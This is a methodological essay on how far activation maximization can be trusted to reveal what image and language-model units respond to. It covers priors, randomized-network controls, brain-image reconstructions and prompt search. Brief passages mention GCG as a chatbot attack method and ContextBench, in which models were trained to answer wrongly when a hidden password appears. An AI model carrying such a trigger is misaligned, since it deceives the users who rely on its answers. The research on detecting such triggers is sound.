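Responses to other stimuli can resolve ambiguities that the most exciting input leaves. In one method from neuroscience, researchers show a neuron random noise and average the stimuli that made it fire. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, simulated this with 120,000 random stimuli and two units that share a filter k. The first unit's firing rate depends on k·x and the second's on (k·x)². The average matched the filter with a correlation of 0.990 for the first unit, but only 0.061 for the second, because x and −x excite that unit equally and cancel out in the average. Measuring how the stimuli before a spike vary, instead of averaging them, recovered the second unit's filter with a correlation of 0.989.

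With the input's norm fixed, activation maximization would find k for the first unit and k or −k for the second, where the average fails. But if it returns k for both, the two pictures don't show that the second unit also responds to −k. The average would reveal this difference.

A 1959 experiment on the frog's eye shows how varying a stimulus that excites a cell can correct a first impression of what the cell responds to. Researchers looked for stimuli that strongly excited a single fibre of the optic nerve, then varied other features to see which mattered. Some fibres responded to small, dark, moving objects, and the researchers called them "bug perceivers". In Dehghani's account, these fibres needed a dark object with a curved edge, and straight edges had no effect. They responded especially well to movement that stopped and started, and a moment of darkness could erase a lasting response.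 The fibres are useful for catching bugs, but these details could not have been predicted from the word "bug" alone. Dehghani concludes that a strong hypothesis about a neuron should predict both what excites it and which changes leave its response the same.

The same reasoning applies to artificial units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized pictures to generate hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them. For a picture of a dog's face, the further evidence depends on the claim:

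| Claim | Another unit that could have the same picture | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| This picture excites the unit | None, since the claim is only about this picture | Run the network once |
| The snout contributes to the activation | A unit that responds only to the fur around it | Remove or replace the snout and measure the change |
| The unit responds to dogs in photographs | A unit that stays silent unless a dog's face fills the image | Measure activations for ordinary photographs of dogs |
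| The unit detects dogs and nothing else | A unit that responds almost as strongly to cars | Measure activations for many photographs without dogs |

The last two claims are independent. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs contain dogs, and a unit is active for 800 of these and for 900 of the others. It responds to 80 percent of the dogs, but only 47 percent of the photographs that activate it contain one. The optimized picture might show a perfect dog whether or not most of the photographs that activate the unit contain one.

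"Nothing else" is the hardest part to support, because a single exception refutes it. If 3,000 random photographs without dogs all fail to activate the unit, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 percent of such photographs would activate it. That bound may be enough for sorting similar photographs, but it doesn't apply to drawings, medical scans or images designed to trigger the unit.

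## How can the prior's share of a picture be measured?

If an optimized input shows a dog with eyes, the eyes may be there because they raise the activation or because a dog without eyes is unlikely under the prior. We can't tell which from the picture alone, but we can change one part of the search, rerun it, and check whether the eyes still appear. For simple units, we can also calculate how much the prior contributes.

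### A local calculation

Suppose a one-pixel input has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit prefers the value m, and its activation falls off on either side with curvature h:

a(x) = −(h/2)(x − m)².

The search maximizes a(x) − x²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x* = [h/(h + 1)] m.

This is a weighted average of the unit's preferred value, m, and the prior's, 0. The prior has a precision (inverse variance) of 1 and the unit adds h, so the unit supplies h/(h + 1) of the total. That is 90 percent for h = 9 and about 9 percent for h = 0.1. With many pixels, we first rescale the inputs so that the prior has variance 1 in every direction, then repeat the calculation along each of the unit's principal directions of curvature.

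Astronomers use a similar number. *Spatial distribution of interstellar dust in the Sun vicinity* (2010) calculates an "averaging index" for each point on its map. Where the index is near 0, the data are poor and the map stays close to the prior whatever the true density is. Where it is near 1, the map shows the average true density around that point.

The precision share describes how firmly the unit fixes the answer, which is different from how far it moves the answer. Four units show the difference:

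| Unit | Unit's share of the precision | Maximizer | Variance of the tilted distribution (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5(x − 5)² | 90% | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| −0.05(x − 5)² | 9% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 3x | 0% | 3 | 1 |
| 0.495x² | −9,900% | 0 | 100 |

The linear unit has no curvature, so its share is zero, yet it moves the maximizer by three of the prior's standard deviations. The last unit curves upwards, as the energy model of a complex cell does, so its share is not a meaningful fraction. Its maximizer doesn't move, and the unit's effect appears only in the variance. A researcher who reports the share should therefore also report the shift in the maximizer and the change in variance.

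### What do the data determine?

Geophysicists face a more extreme version of the problem, because they want the Earth's density at every depth but have a limited number of measurements, such as its mass and the frequencies at which it vibrates. Backus and Gilbert (1970) asked which averages of the density the data determine, instead of looking for a single best model.

If density m(r) depends on the distance r from the centre, each measurement is approximately a weighted average of it, ∫Gᵢ(r)m(r)dr, with known weights Gᵢ. Adding the measurements together in proportions cᵢ gives another average, with weights

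A(r) = Σ cᵢGᵢ(r).

The method chooses the cᵢ so that A(r) is concentrated around the depth of interest. Every model that fits the data exactly must have the same average density when weighted by A(r). A narrower peak locates the density more precisely but increases the error from noise, which limits how narrow the peak can be while the average stays accurate enough. UC San Diego's lecture notes *A brief look at resolution analysis* explain that this is useful because researchers usually adjust a starting model until it fits the data, and the final model can keep features of the starting model that the data don't require. An optimized input can keep parts of its starting image in the same way.

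Suppose we measure the activation of a linear unit with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, but only on images whose first two pixels are equal. The measurements determine w₁ + w₂ and w₃, but not w₁ − w₂. A generator restricted to such images gave the same picture for the units with weights (3, −1, 2), (1, 1, 2) and (−1, 3, 2) because all three have w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 2.

The data place no limit on w₁ itself, because w₂ can always compensate. *Linear inference problems with deterministic constraints* (2021) derives the general rule that, unless some combination of the data gives the desired quantity exactly, it can take any value until we add assumptions. If we assume that every weight lies between −3 and 3, w₁ must lie between −1 and 3. A stronger assumption could narrow this range to a single value, but the data would not have identified that value. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial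 Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same distinction between a prior that selects a model and evidence that identifies one.

### Hallucination maps

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) apply similar reasoning to medical images in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*. They split a reconstructed image into a measurement component, which the scanner's data can determine stably, and a null component, which has to come from the prior.

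They define a *hallucination map* for each component. The measurement map shows where the reconstruction differs from what the data alone imply, so computing it doesn't require the true image. The null map shows where the reconstruction differs from the true object, so it is mainly useful in simulations, where the true object is known.

In one simulation, a magnetic resonance scanner collected only a third of the usual data. A neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains reconstructed other adult brains with visibly fewer hallucinations than two methods that don't learn from other images. On scans of children with epilepsy, the network lost this advantage and added false structures. The maps also help separate the prior's errors from other errors. In one adult scan, all three methods produced the same false structure. It came from noise in the measurements, and the null-component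 map correctly left it out.

A linear unit measures an image only along the direction of its weights. For the unit with weights (3, −1, 2), the correlated Gaussian prior gave the picture (2.1, 1.7, 2.0), which we can split like this:

(2.1, 1.7, 2.0) = (1.84, −0.61, 1.23) + (0.26, 2.31, 0.77).

The first part is proportional to the weights and produces the entire activation of 8.6. The second part has no effect on the activation, but it makes up 53 percent of the picture's squared length and all of the second pixel's brightness.

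For a nonlinear unit, we can use the gradient at the picture in place of the weights, but the split then holds only for small changes. If the search uses a squared L2 penalty, the gradient at an unconstrained maximizer is proportional to the picture, so the part of the picture perpendicular to the gradient is zero even though the penalty influenced the result.

### Switching the unit off

The simplest test is often to run the whole procedure with the activation multiplied by zero. A penalty on pixels then gives a blank image or something close to the starting image, and a generator gives its ordinary images. If most of these images have a feature, such as an object in the centre, its presence in the optimized pictures is weak evidence about the unit.

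If a feature appears more often with the unit switched on, concluding that the unit responds to that feature is less safe. Suppose a generator draws grass in 20 percent of its images with a "lawn mower" unit switched off and in 95 percent with it switched on. We would see the same numbers if the unit responded only to mowers and the generator put 95 percent of its mowers on grass.

A better control is to have the generator produce pictures of mowers without using the unit, for example from a text prompt. If 95 percent of those mowers also stand on grass, the unit need not have contributed to the grass at all. If only half do, the unit probably responds to grass or to something that usually accompanies it.

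### Randomizing the network

We can also keep the prior and replace the network's learned weights with random ones. If the picture hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what the network learned.

*Feature Accentuation* tried this on a photograph of a junco, a small bird, altering it to excite each of four class outputs. With the trained network, the changes moved the image towards the chosen bird. As the researchers randomized more layers, starting from the output, the changes first moved the image towards seemingly random targets and then stopped, because the regularizer dominated. The method therefore passes the basic check that its pictures depend on the weights.

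However, the penalty's strength stayed the same throughout. Randomizing a network can also shrink its gradients, and a fixed penalty would then suppress any change, whatever pattern the gradients contain. A fairer comparison would adjust the penalty so that both searches change the image by a similar amount.

Untrained networks don't always give poor pictures. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) synthesized textures with an untrained VGG network and found larger structures when it matched more layers. It argues that if an untrained network gives visualizations similar to a trained one's, they reflect the architecture, not the training. But texture synthesis, unlike activation maximization, copies statistics from an existing image, which could supply much of the structure.

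### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as estimates and proposes testing them statistically against random networks. The researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, then applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

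With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on any layer of the language model BERT could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers preserve some of the information in their input, so a probe that beats chance doesn't show that the network learned anything relevant.

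For optimized inputs, the result depends on the score used. How well people who see only the pictures can predict the unit's activations on new photographs is a better score than the activation reached or how recognizable the picture is. A search can excite random units too, and their activations may be on a different scale. A generator can also draw a recognizable object for a random unit.

Suppose viewers correctly choose the more exciting of two photographs 75 percent of the time for a trained unit. If all 20 randomized networks score lower, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them score at least 75 percent, p is 3/21, or 0.14. Some random units might well score above 50 percent, for instance by responding to a colour that viewers can see in the picture.

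A low p-value would show that the pictures convey more about the trained unit than we would expect from a random one. It wouldn't show that the viewers' description is the only one that fits. The two fur units could both pass the test, even though they respond very differently to half an image of fur. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. It suggests other comparisons for other questions, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. It also exempts exploratory work, so a researcher who uses pictures only to generate hypotheses doesn't need the test yet.

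### Changing the prior's strength

If we multiply the penalty in the one-pixel example by λ, the maximizer becomes hm/(h + λ). Raising λ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the maximizer by about 0.1 percent when h = 9 and 0.9 percent when h = 0.1. Dividing these drops by the 1 percent increase in λ gives approximately the prior's share of the precision, which is 10 percent in the first case and 91 percent in the second. We can therefore estimate the share by changing the penalty's strength slightly, even when we can't calculate the curvature.

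A pattern can stay the same at every prior strength λ and still be shaped by the prior. For a linear unit with weights w and a Gaussian prior with covariance C, the maximizer is Cw/λ, so changing λ affects only the picture's contrast. With the correlated prior, the picture is always proportional to (2.1, 1.7, 2.0). Someone who tried every λ from 0.01 to 100 would find a bright second pixel each time and might wrongly attribute it to the unit.

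The result of removing the prior entirely is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues got noise when they ran their "bell pepper" search without a regularizer, but that doesn't show that the regularizer supplies the pepper in recognizable pictures.

### Swapping the prior

Replacing the prior with a very different one, as Wang and Ponce did with their two generators, can reveal effects of the prior that changing its strength can't. In the three-input example, switching to the L2 ball turns the bright second pixel dark. But a feature that appears under both priors is good evidence about the unit only if the priors don't share a bias. Two generators trained on the same photographs, for example, may both put mowers on grass.

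In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) compared feature inversion with and without image priors, trying to recover photographs from the activations of the 19-layer network VGG19. Without an image prior, they got reasonable results up to about layer 11. An untrained generator, which contributes only its architecture, extended this to layer 13, and a generator trained on photographs extended it to layer 15.

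They conclude that late layers preserve much of the image. This is plausible because the generator produced something similar to the original photograph without direct access to it. But the activations at layer 15 were not enough on their own to do this, and the trained generator helped choose among the many images that match them.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Shirakawa and colleagues mainly studied attempts to reconstruct what a person is seeing from fMRI recordings. They examined two methods that translate brain activity into features, including features of a text description, and pass these to a diffusion model that generates an image. The images look very realistic.

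One of the methods generated five images per recording and showed the one most similar to the photograph the person had seen. To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's responses among the test photographs, so the recordings no longer carried information about which photograph the person had seen. They still got convincing pictures by choosing the best of five. If an image has a 20 percent chance of resembling the target by luck, the best of five will resemble it 67 percent of the time.

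Lucky guesses could often match the photographs because the photographs lacked variety. They fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes and tennis, and the test photographs closely resembled some of the training ones. On another dataset, whose test images came from new categories, both methods produced realistic but inaccurate images, even for simple geometric shapes. An older method without text guidance worked on both datasets.

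A popular score can hide this failure. It measures how often a reconstruction is closer to the correct image than to another test image. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the method always gets the category right but knows nothing else. Its expected score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1,

which is 95 percent when k = 10.

Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators the correct features of each photograph, as if the translation from brain activity had been perfect. The resulting images matched the photographs roughly in meaning but not in appearance, so better recordings alone could not have made these methods faithful. Before using a generator for activation maximization, we can check whether it can reproduce photographs that strongly excite the unit.

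Bayes' rule explains why realistic reconstructions mislead readers so easily. Suppose 20 percent of reconstructions are accurate and all of those look realistic. If only 5 percent of inaccurate ones look realistic, a realistic image has an 83 percent chance of being accurate. If a better generator makes 90 percent of inaccurate ones look realistic, the chance falls to 22 percent.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose measuring how much a reconstruction depends on the brain data by replacing each recording with one from another trial, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how far the score falls. They have not yet validated this measure, but we can adapt it by swapping one unit's pictures for another's. Suppose viewers predict a unit's activations correctly 80 percent of the time from its own pictures and 60 percent of the time from another unit's, where guessing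 would give 50 percent. Then 20 of the 30 points above chance depend on having the right unit's pictures.

The choice of replacement matters. If we replace "hartebeest" with "pool table", a picture of any antelope will pass the test. Replacing it with "impala" shows whether the picture contains anything specific to hartebeests.

### Predicting new activations

Each of these tests changes how we make the picture. To test a conclusion drawn from the picture, we have to use it to predict activations on new images. These should include ordinary photographs, since Geirhos and colleagues found that most layers of Inception-V1 process photographs differently from optimized inputs.

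We can also remove a feature such as grass from photographs, but we have to replace it with something. If a pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, replacing it with 0 lowers the activation by 1.8, replacing it with 0.5 lowers it by 0.8, and replacing it with 1 raises it by 0.2.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues studied this problem with heatmaps in *Back to the Baseline* (2024). They replaced the pixels that each heatmap marked as important and measured how quickly the class output fell. The ranking of more than 15 heatmap methods depended heavily on the replacement, which could be noise, a single colour or a shuffled version of the region. Replacements that removed more information tended to make the image less like anything the network had seen. It is therefore safer to try several replacements, and to make edits of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control.

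### Where did the dumbbell's arms come from?

Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published pictures in *Inceptionism* that they had made by exciting the outputs of an image classifier. They reported that the pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached, and suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The prior favoured images in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, as they are in photographs. Such a prior can make an arm smoother, but it contains no information about arms. Because the prior was this weak, it is clear that the arms in the dumbbell images must have come from the network, whose gradient for "dumbbell" favoured arm-like patterns.

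If the engineers had used a generator trained on the same photographs, it would have learned that dumbbells come with arms, and might have drawn them even if the classifier's output didn't depend on arms at all. The same picture would then not show whether the arms came from the classifier or the generator. Switching the unit off wouldn't show this either, because the generator might rarely draw arms until something makes it draw a dumbbell.

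Replacing the arms in the generated picture with several different things would help show where they came from. If the activation stays the same each time, it doesn't depend on the arms in that picture, and the generator probably supplied them. If the activation falls, it does depend on the arms, but the generator might have drawn them anyway. In that case either the output or the generator would have been enough to produce them, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

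Even with the smoothness prior, we can't tell from the arms how the classifier treats a dumbbell lying on the floor. To find out, we would have to compare its output for photographs of dumbbells with arms, dumbbells without arms, and arms without dumbbells.

### What a published visualization should report

Zhang and colleagues also propose ten items that studies of imagined images should report. When they applied the list to ten published studies, none reported every applicable item in a form that readers could fully check. For an optimized input, a shorter list would cover most of the problems above:

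- the exact number that the search maximized, including whether it was a logit or a probability
- the penalties and their strengths, any generator and its training data, the starting images, the optimizer and the number of steps
- how many searches the researchers ran, and the rule they used to choose which pictures to show
- pictures from the same procedure with the unit switched off, with another unit in its place and with random weights
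- pictures made with a very different prior
- the activation reached, compared with the unit's range on ordinary photographs
- the claim drawn from the picture, and how well it predicts activations on new and edited photographs.

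## Does the same analysis hold for language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The input problem is to find a prompt t = (t₁, …, tₙ) that makes a unit's activation a(t) as large as possible. If we limit the prompt's length, there are finitely many prompts, so at least one must reach the maximum. But Gemma 2, a family of language models, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which gives about 10^54 prompts of ten tokens, too many to try them all.

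For single tokens, we can check every option. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this for models that score chatbot answers, but uses approximate methods for longer responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, ran Gemma-2-2B on 255,994 tokens, one at a time. One sparse-autoencoder feature had an activation of zero every time, so all 255,994 tokens tie as maximizers. When the researchers put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated the feature, with "soundness" the highest at 9.75. If a gradient search starts from an input where the activation is zero, the gradient is also zero, unless the search maximizes the feature's value before the cutoff at zero.

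### Searching without small steps

We can't change a token by a small amount, the way we can make a pixel one percent brighter. The usual workaround is to write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. The derivative of the activation with respect to this list estimates how much each possible replacement would change the activation.

The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly between tokens. Suppose the network represents each token by one number x, and the activation is a(x) = 2x − x². At x = 0 the slope is 2, so the estimate predicts that replacing the token there will raise the activation by 2 if the new token is at x = 1 and by 6 if it is at x = 3. The actual changes are +1 and −3.

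Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method first used to attack chatbots, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist single-token swaps. It then tries swaps from the shortlist, measures the activation of each resulting prompt and keeps the best one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested these shortlists on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps that raised the activation, tokens near the bottom of the list were almost as common as tokens near the top. Tokens near the top still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient is weakly informative.

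The results also vary a lot between runs. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) ran 60 searches from random prompts on one neuron of the model Pythia-12B. The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Final activations varied much less in the XDream experiments on images.

One reason is that a search can get stuck at a prompt that no single-token swap improves, even if changing two tokens at once would. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers likely. The better of two methods found the password "flower" in 5.1 percent of cases, but neither method found "blooming flower". The researchers suggest the search gets no signal until the whole password is in place.

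### Fluency as a prior

Prompts from GCG usually make no sense. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024) describes them as random or glitch tokens, which are of limited use for understanding what a network responds to. Thompson and colleagues added a fluency penalty, so that the search maximizes

a(t) + (λ/n) log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt. The term −log p(t)/n is the prompt's *cross-entropy*, which is low for predictable text. Like the penalties on images, this one acts as a prior. For prompts of a fixed length n, the best prompt is the mode of the tilted distribution with β = n/λ. Unlike total variation, the prior is a proper distribution, and software can compute it for any prompt.

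Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), runs GCG-style swaps on several prompts at once, each with its own λ. In one experiment, they looked for prompts after which Pythia would predict "dog", and banned prompts that contained the word. The activation was the lead of "dog" over its closest rival, measured in logits. Scoring three of the published prompts at different values of λ gives:

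| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 4.28 | −2.0 | −5.9 | **−44.4** |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.7 | **−2.1** | −50.1 |
| "canine reading Bh triv", then code fragments | 4.62 | 9.84 | **3.6** | −5.2 | −93.8 |

Each prompt wins at one value of λ. At λ = 10, the winner doesn't even make "dog" the most likely next token.

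A strong fluency penalty removes the code fragments, but it can also remove unusual text that is informative. The Pythia neuron in the 60 searches responds to phrases such as "for example". It also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations of phrases such as "example f.ie.", which are rare in ordinary text. These combinations suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and combines the results.

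The most fluent text isn't the most natural either, because the mode is again unrepresentative. Graham and colleagues note that a prompt with very low cross-entropy often repeats one word, so they report only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is generous, because at 9 a typical token has a probability of only about 1 in 8,100.

### What fluency costs

*ContextBench* includes 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, and its detailed results cover the 102 from Gemma-2-2B. Graham and colleagues compared GCG and EPO with two extensions of EPO that can change many tokens at once. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the prompts. In the other, called inpainting, a second model keeps the most activating tokens and rewrites most of the rest. They also asked GPT-4o to write prompts on its own from a description of the feature and examples of text that activates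 it. The table shows how often each method reached a higher activation than the strongest corpus examples and than EPO, within the permitted range of fluency:

| Method | Beats corpus examples | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | – |
| EPO with GPT-4o | 95% | 57% |
| EPO with inpainting | 97% | 60% |
| GCG | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 3% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for inpainting's win rate against EPO is 50.5 to 69.6 percent, which barely excludes an even split. Activations averaged 3.1 times the corpus maximum for EPO and 3.8 times for inpainting, but these averages are less reliable than the win rates. One corpus example scores 35 on this scale, where the strongest corpus example should score 1.

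Cardoso and colleagues compared methods on 486 features of the same model and ignored fluency when scoring them. GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of features, compared with 6 percent in *ContextBench*. The scoring rule probably explains much of this reversal, because most GCG prompts in *ContextBench* fell outside the permitted range of fluency. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as prompt length and the number of independent GCG searches.

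Their own method, ADAPT, first builds prompts from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, then edits them with a random mix of gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that variants of one prompt don't replace all the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent of features and than EPO on 79 percent.

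Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations on 50 mostly difficult features. Three raters judged prompts for 60 features, and the penalty did not significantly change their ratings. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (correlation 0.645). There was no such relation in the first image searches that used a generator.

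However, the raters could see an explanation of each feature and corpus examples that activate it, and the top rating required a close match with those examples. A prompt that revealed a pattern missing from the corpus would therefore have lost a point. This makes the ratings better evidence that prompts recover known patterns than that they reveal new ones.

### A corpus is also a prior

The most common alternative to optimization is to run the model on a large corpus and keep the text that activates the unit most. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, pools such text from chatbot conversations and web pages. Searching a corpus amounts to using a prior that gives equal probability to every text in the corpus and zero to all others, so changing the corpus changes the prior.

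*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of corpus can matter. The researchers studied BERT, which turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone with only one corpus would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it. Across four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

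Random directions in activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten sentence lists for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of random sets of sentences. There were only 25 lists for neurons and 33 for random directions, so the true rates for the two could differ by about 20 points in either direction. Even so, a clear pattern among the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron is special.

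Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble each other, and they differ from one corpus to another.

Some patterns persisted across corpora. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened in all four corpora for 1.9 percent of neuron–word pairs. Chance alone would produce such a trend in a single corpus only 1.7 percent of the time, and in all four far less often. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that testing a description on other corpora can rule out one that fits only the first corpus, but doesn't show whether the model uses the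 direction.

Sparse-autoencoder features can mislead in the same way. For one Gemma feature, most of the 45 available corpus examples centred on the word "the". Liu and colleagues scanned single tokens and found 22 that activated the feature but appeared in none of those examples, including the Italian "Nella" and "Nei", which mean "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated it. But the same scan found nothing for the "Despite" feature, because it tested tokens without context.

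Optimization doesn't always outperform a corpus search when the prompts have to be fluent. Thompson and colleagues tried to activate random directions in Pythia, and EPO reached the highest activations when cross-entropy was unlimited, but a search through 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better when cross-entropy had to be below 6. For the "example" neuron, however, EPO found prompts that produced higher activations than the corpus search did, even at a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of ordinary text.

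### Separating features that occur together

Cardoso and colleagues argue that synthesis can separate features that are correlated in a corpus. If nearly all the cooking texts in a corpus are in French, we can't tell from the top examples whether a unit responds to cooking or to French. A search can also try English recipes and French poems.

A fluency prior can bring the correlation back. Suppose a unit responds to cooking in either language, and the language model considers a French recipe 19 times as probable as its English translation. If both prompts have n tokens, the French one wins whenever

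(λ/n) log 19 > a(English) − a(French).

If the activations are equal, the French recipe scores higher for every positive λ. With n = 12, it still scores higher if the activation for the English recipe is greater by up to 0.25 at λ = 1, or up to 2.5 at λ = 10. The optimized prompt would then be in French for the same reason as the top corpus examples.

Setting λ to zero doesn't entirely remove this bias from ADAPT, because the language model also proposes the starting prompts and many of the swaps. A better test is to write the same recipe in both languages and compare the activations.

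### What carries over from images

Some of the earlier results, including the bounds on how much retraining can change the maximum activation and the tilted distribution, also hold for prompts because their proofs don't use continuity. Retraining doesn't change the best prompt if its activation exceeds every other prompt's by more than twice the largest change in activation. Otherwise, the new best prompt may share no tokens with the old one.

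Arguments based on concavity and curvature don't carry over to language models, because prompts are discrete. We can instead measure how much the activation falls when we replace a token. Thompson and colleagues did this with 32 candidate replacements at each position. For a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia, the tokens near the end of the prompt mattered most, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier tokens.

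The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. In one story from *ContextBench*, a character installs new locks and an alarm system, and the model predicts the word "secure" to describe the house. Adding the single word "however" makes "vulnerable" the likely continuation.

Inferring a unit's behaviour from its extremes also has the same limits in language models, except where we can test every input. The single-token scan measures a feature's response to every one-token prompt, but the "Despite" feature shows that these responses may reveal little about its response to longer prompts. The prompts that activate a unit strongly can also differ from those that activate it weakly. When the "example" neuron's activation is above 5, the prompt almost always contains a phrase related to examples, but many other kinds of prompt produce activations up to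 5.

As with optimized images, a language model may process optimized prompts differently from ordinary text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes an earlier study of two language models in which optimized prompts tended to trigger different internal pathways from natural ones.
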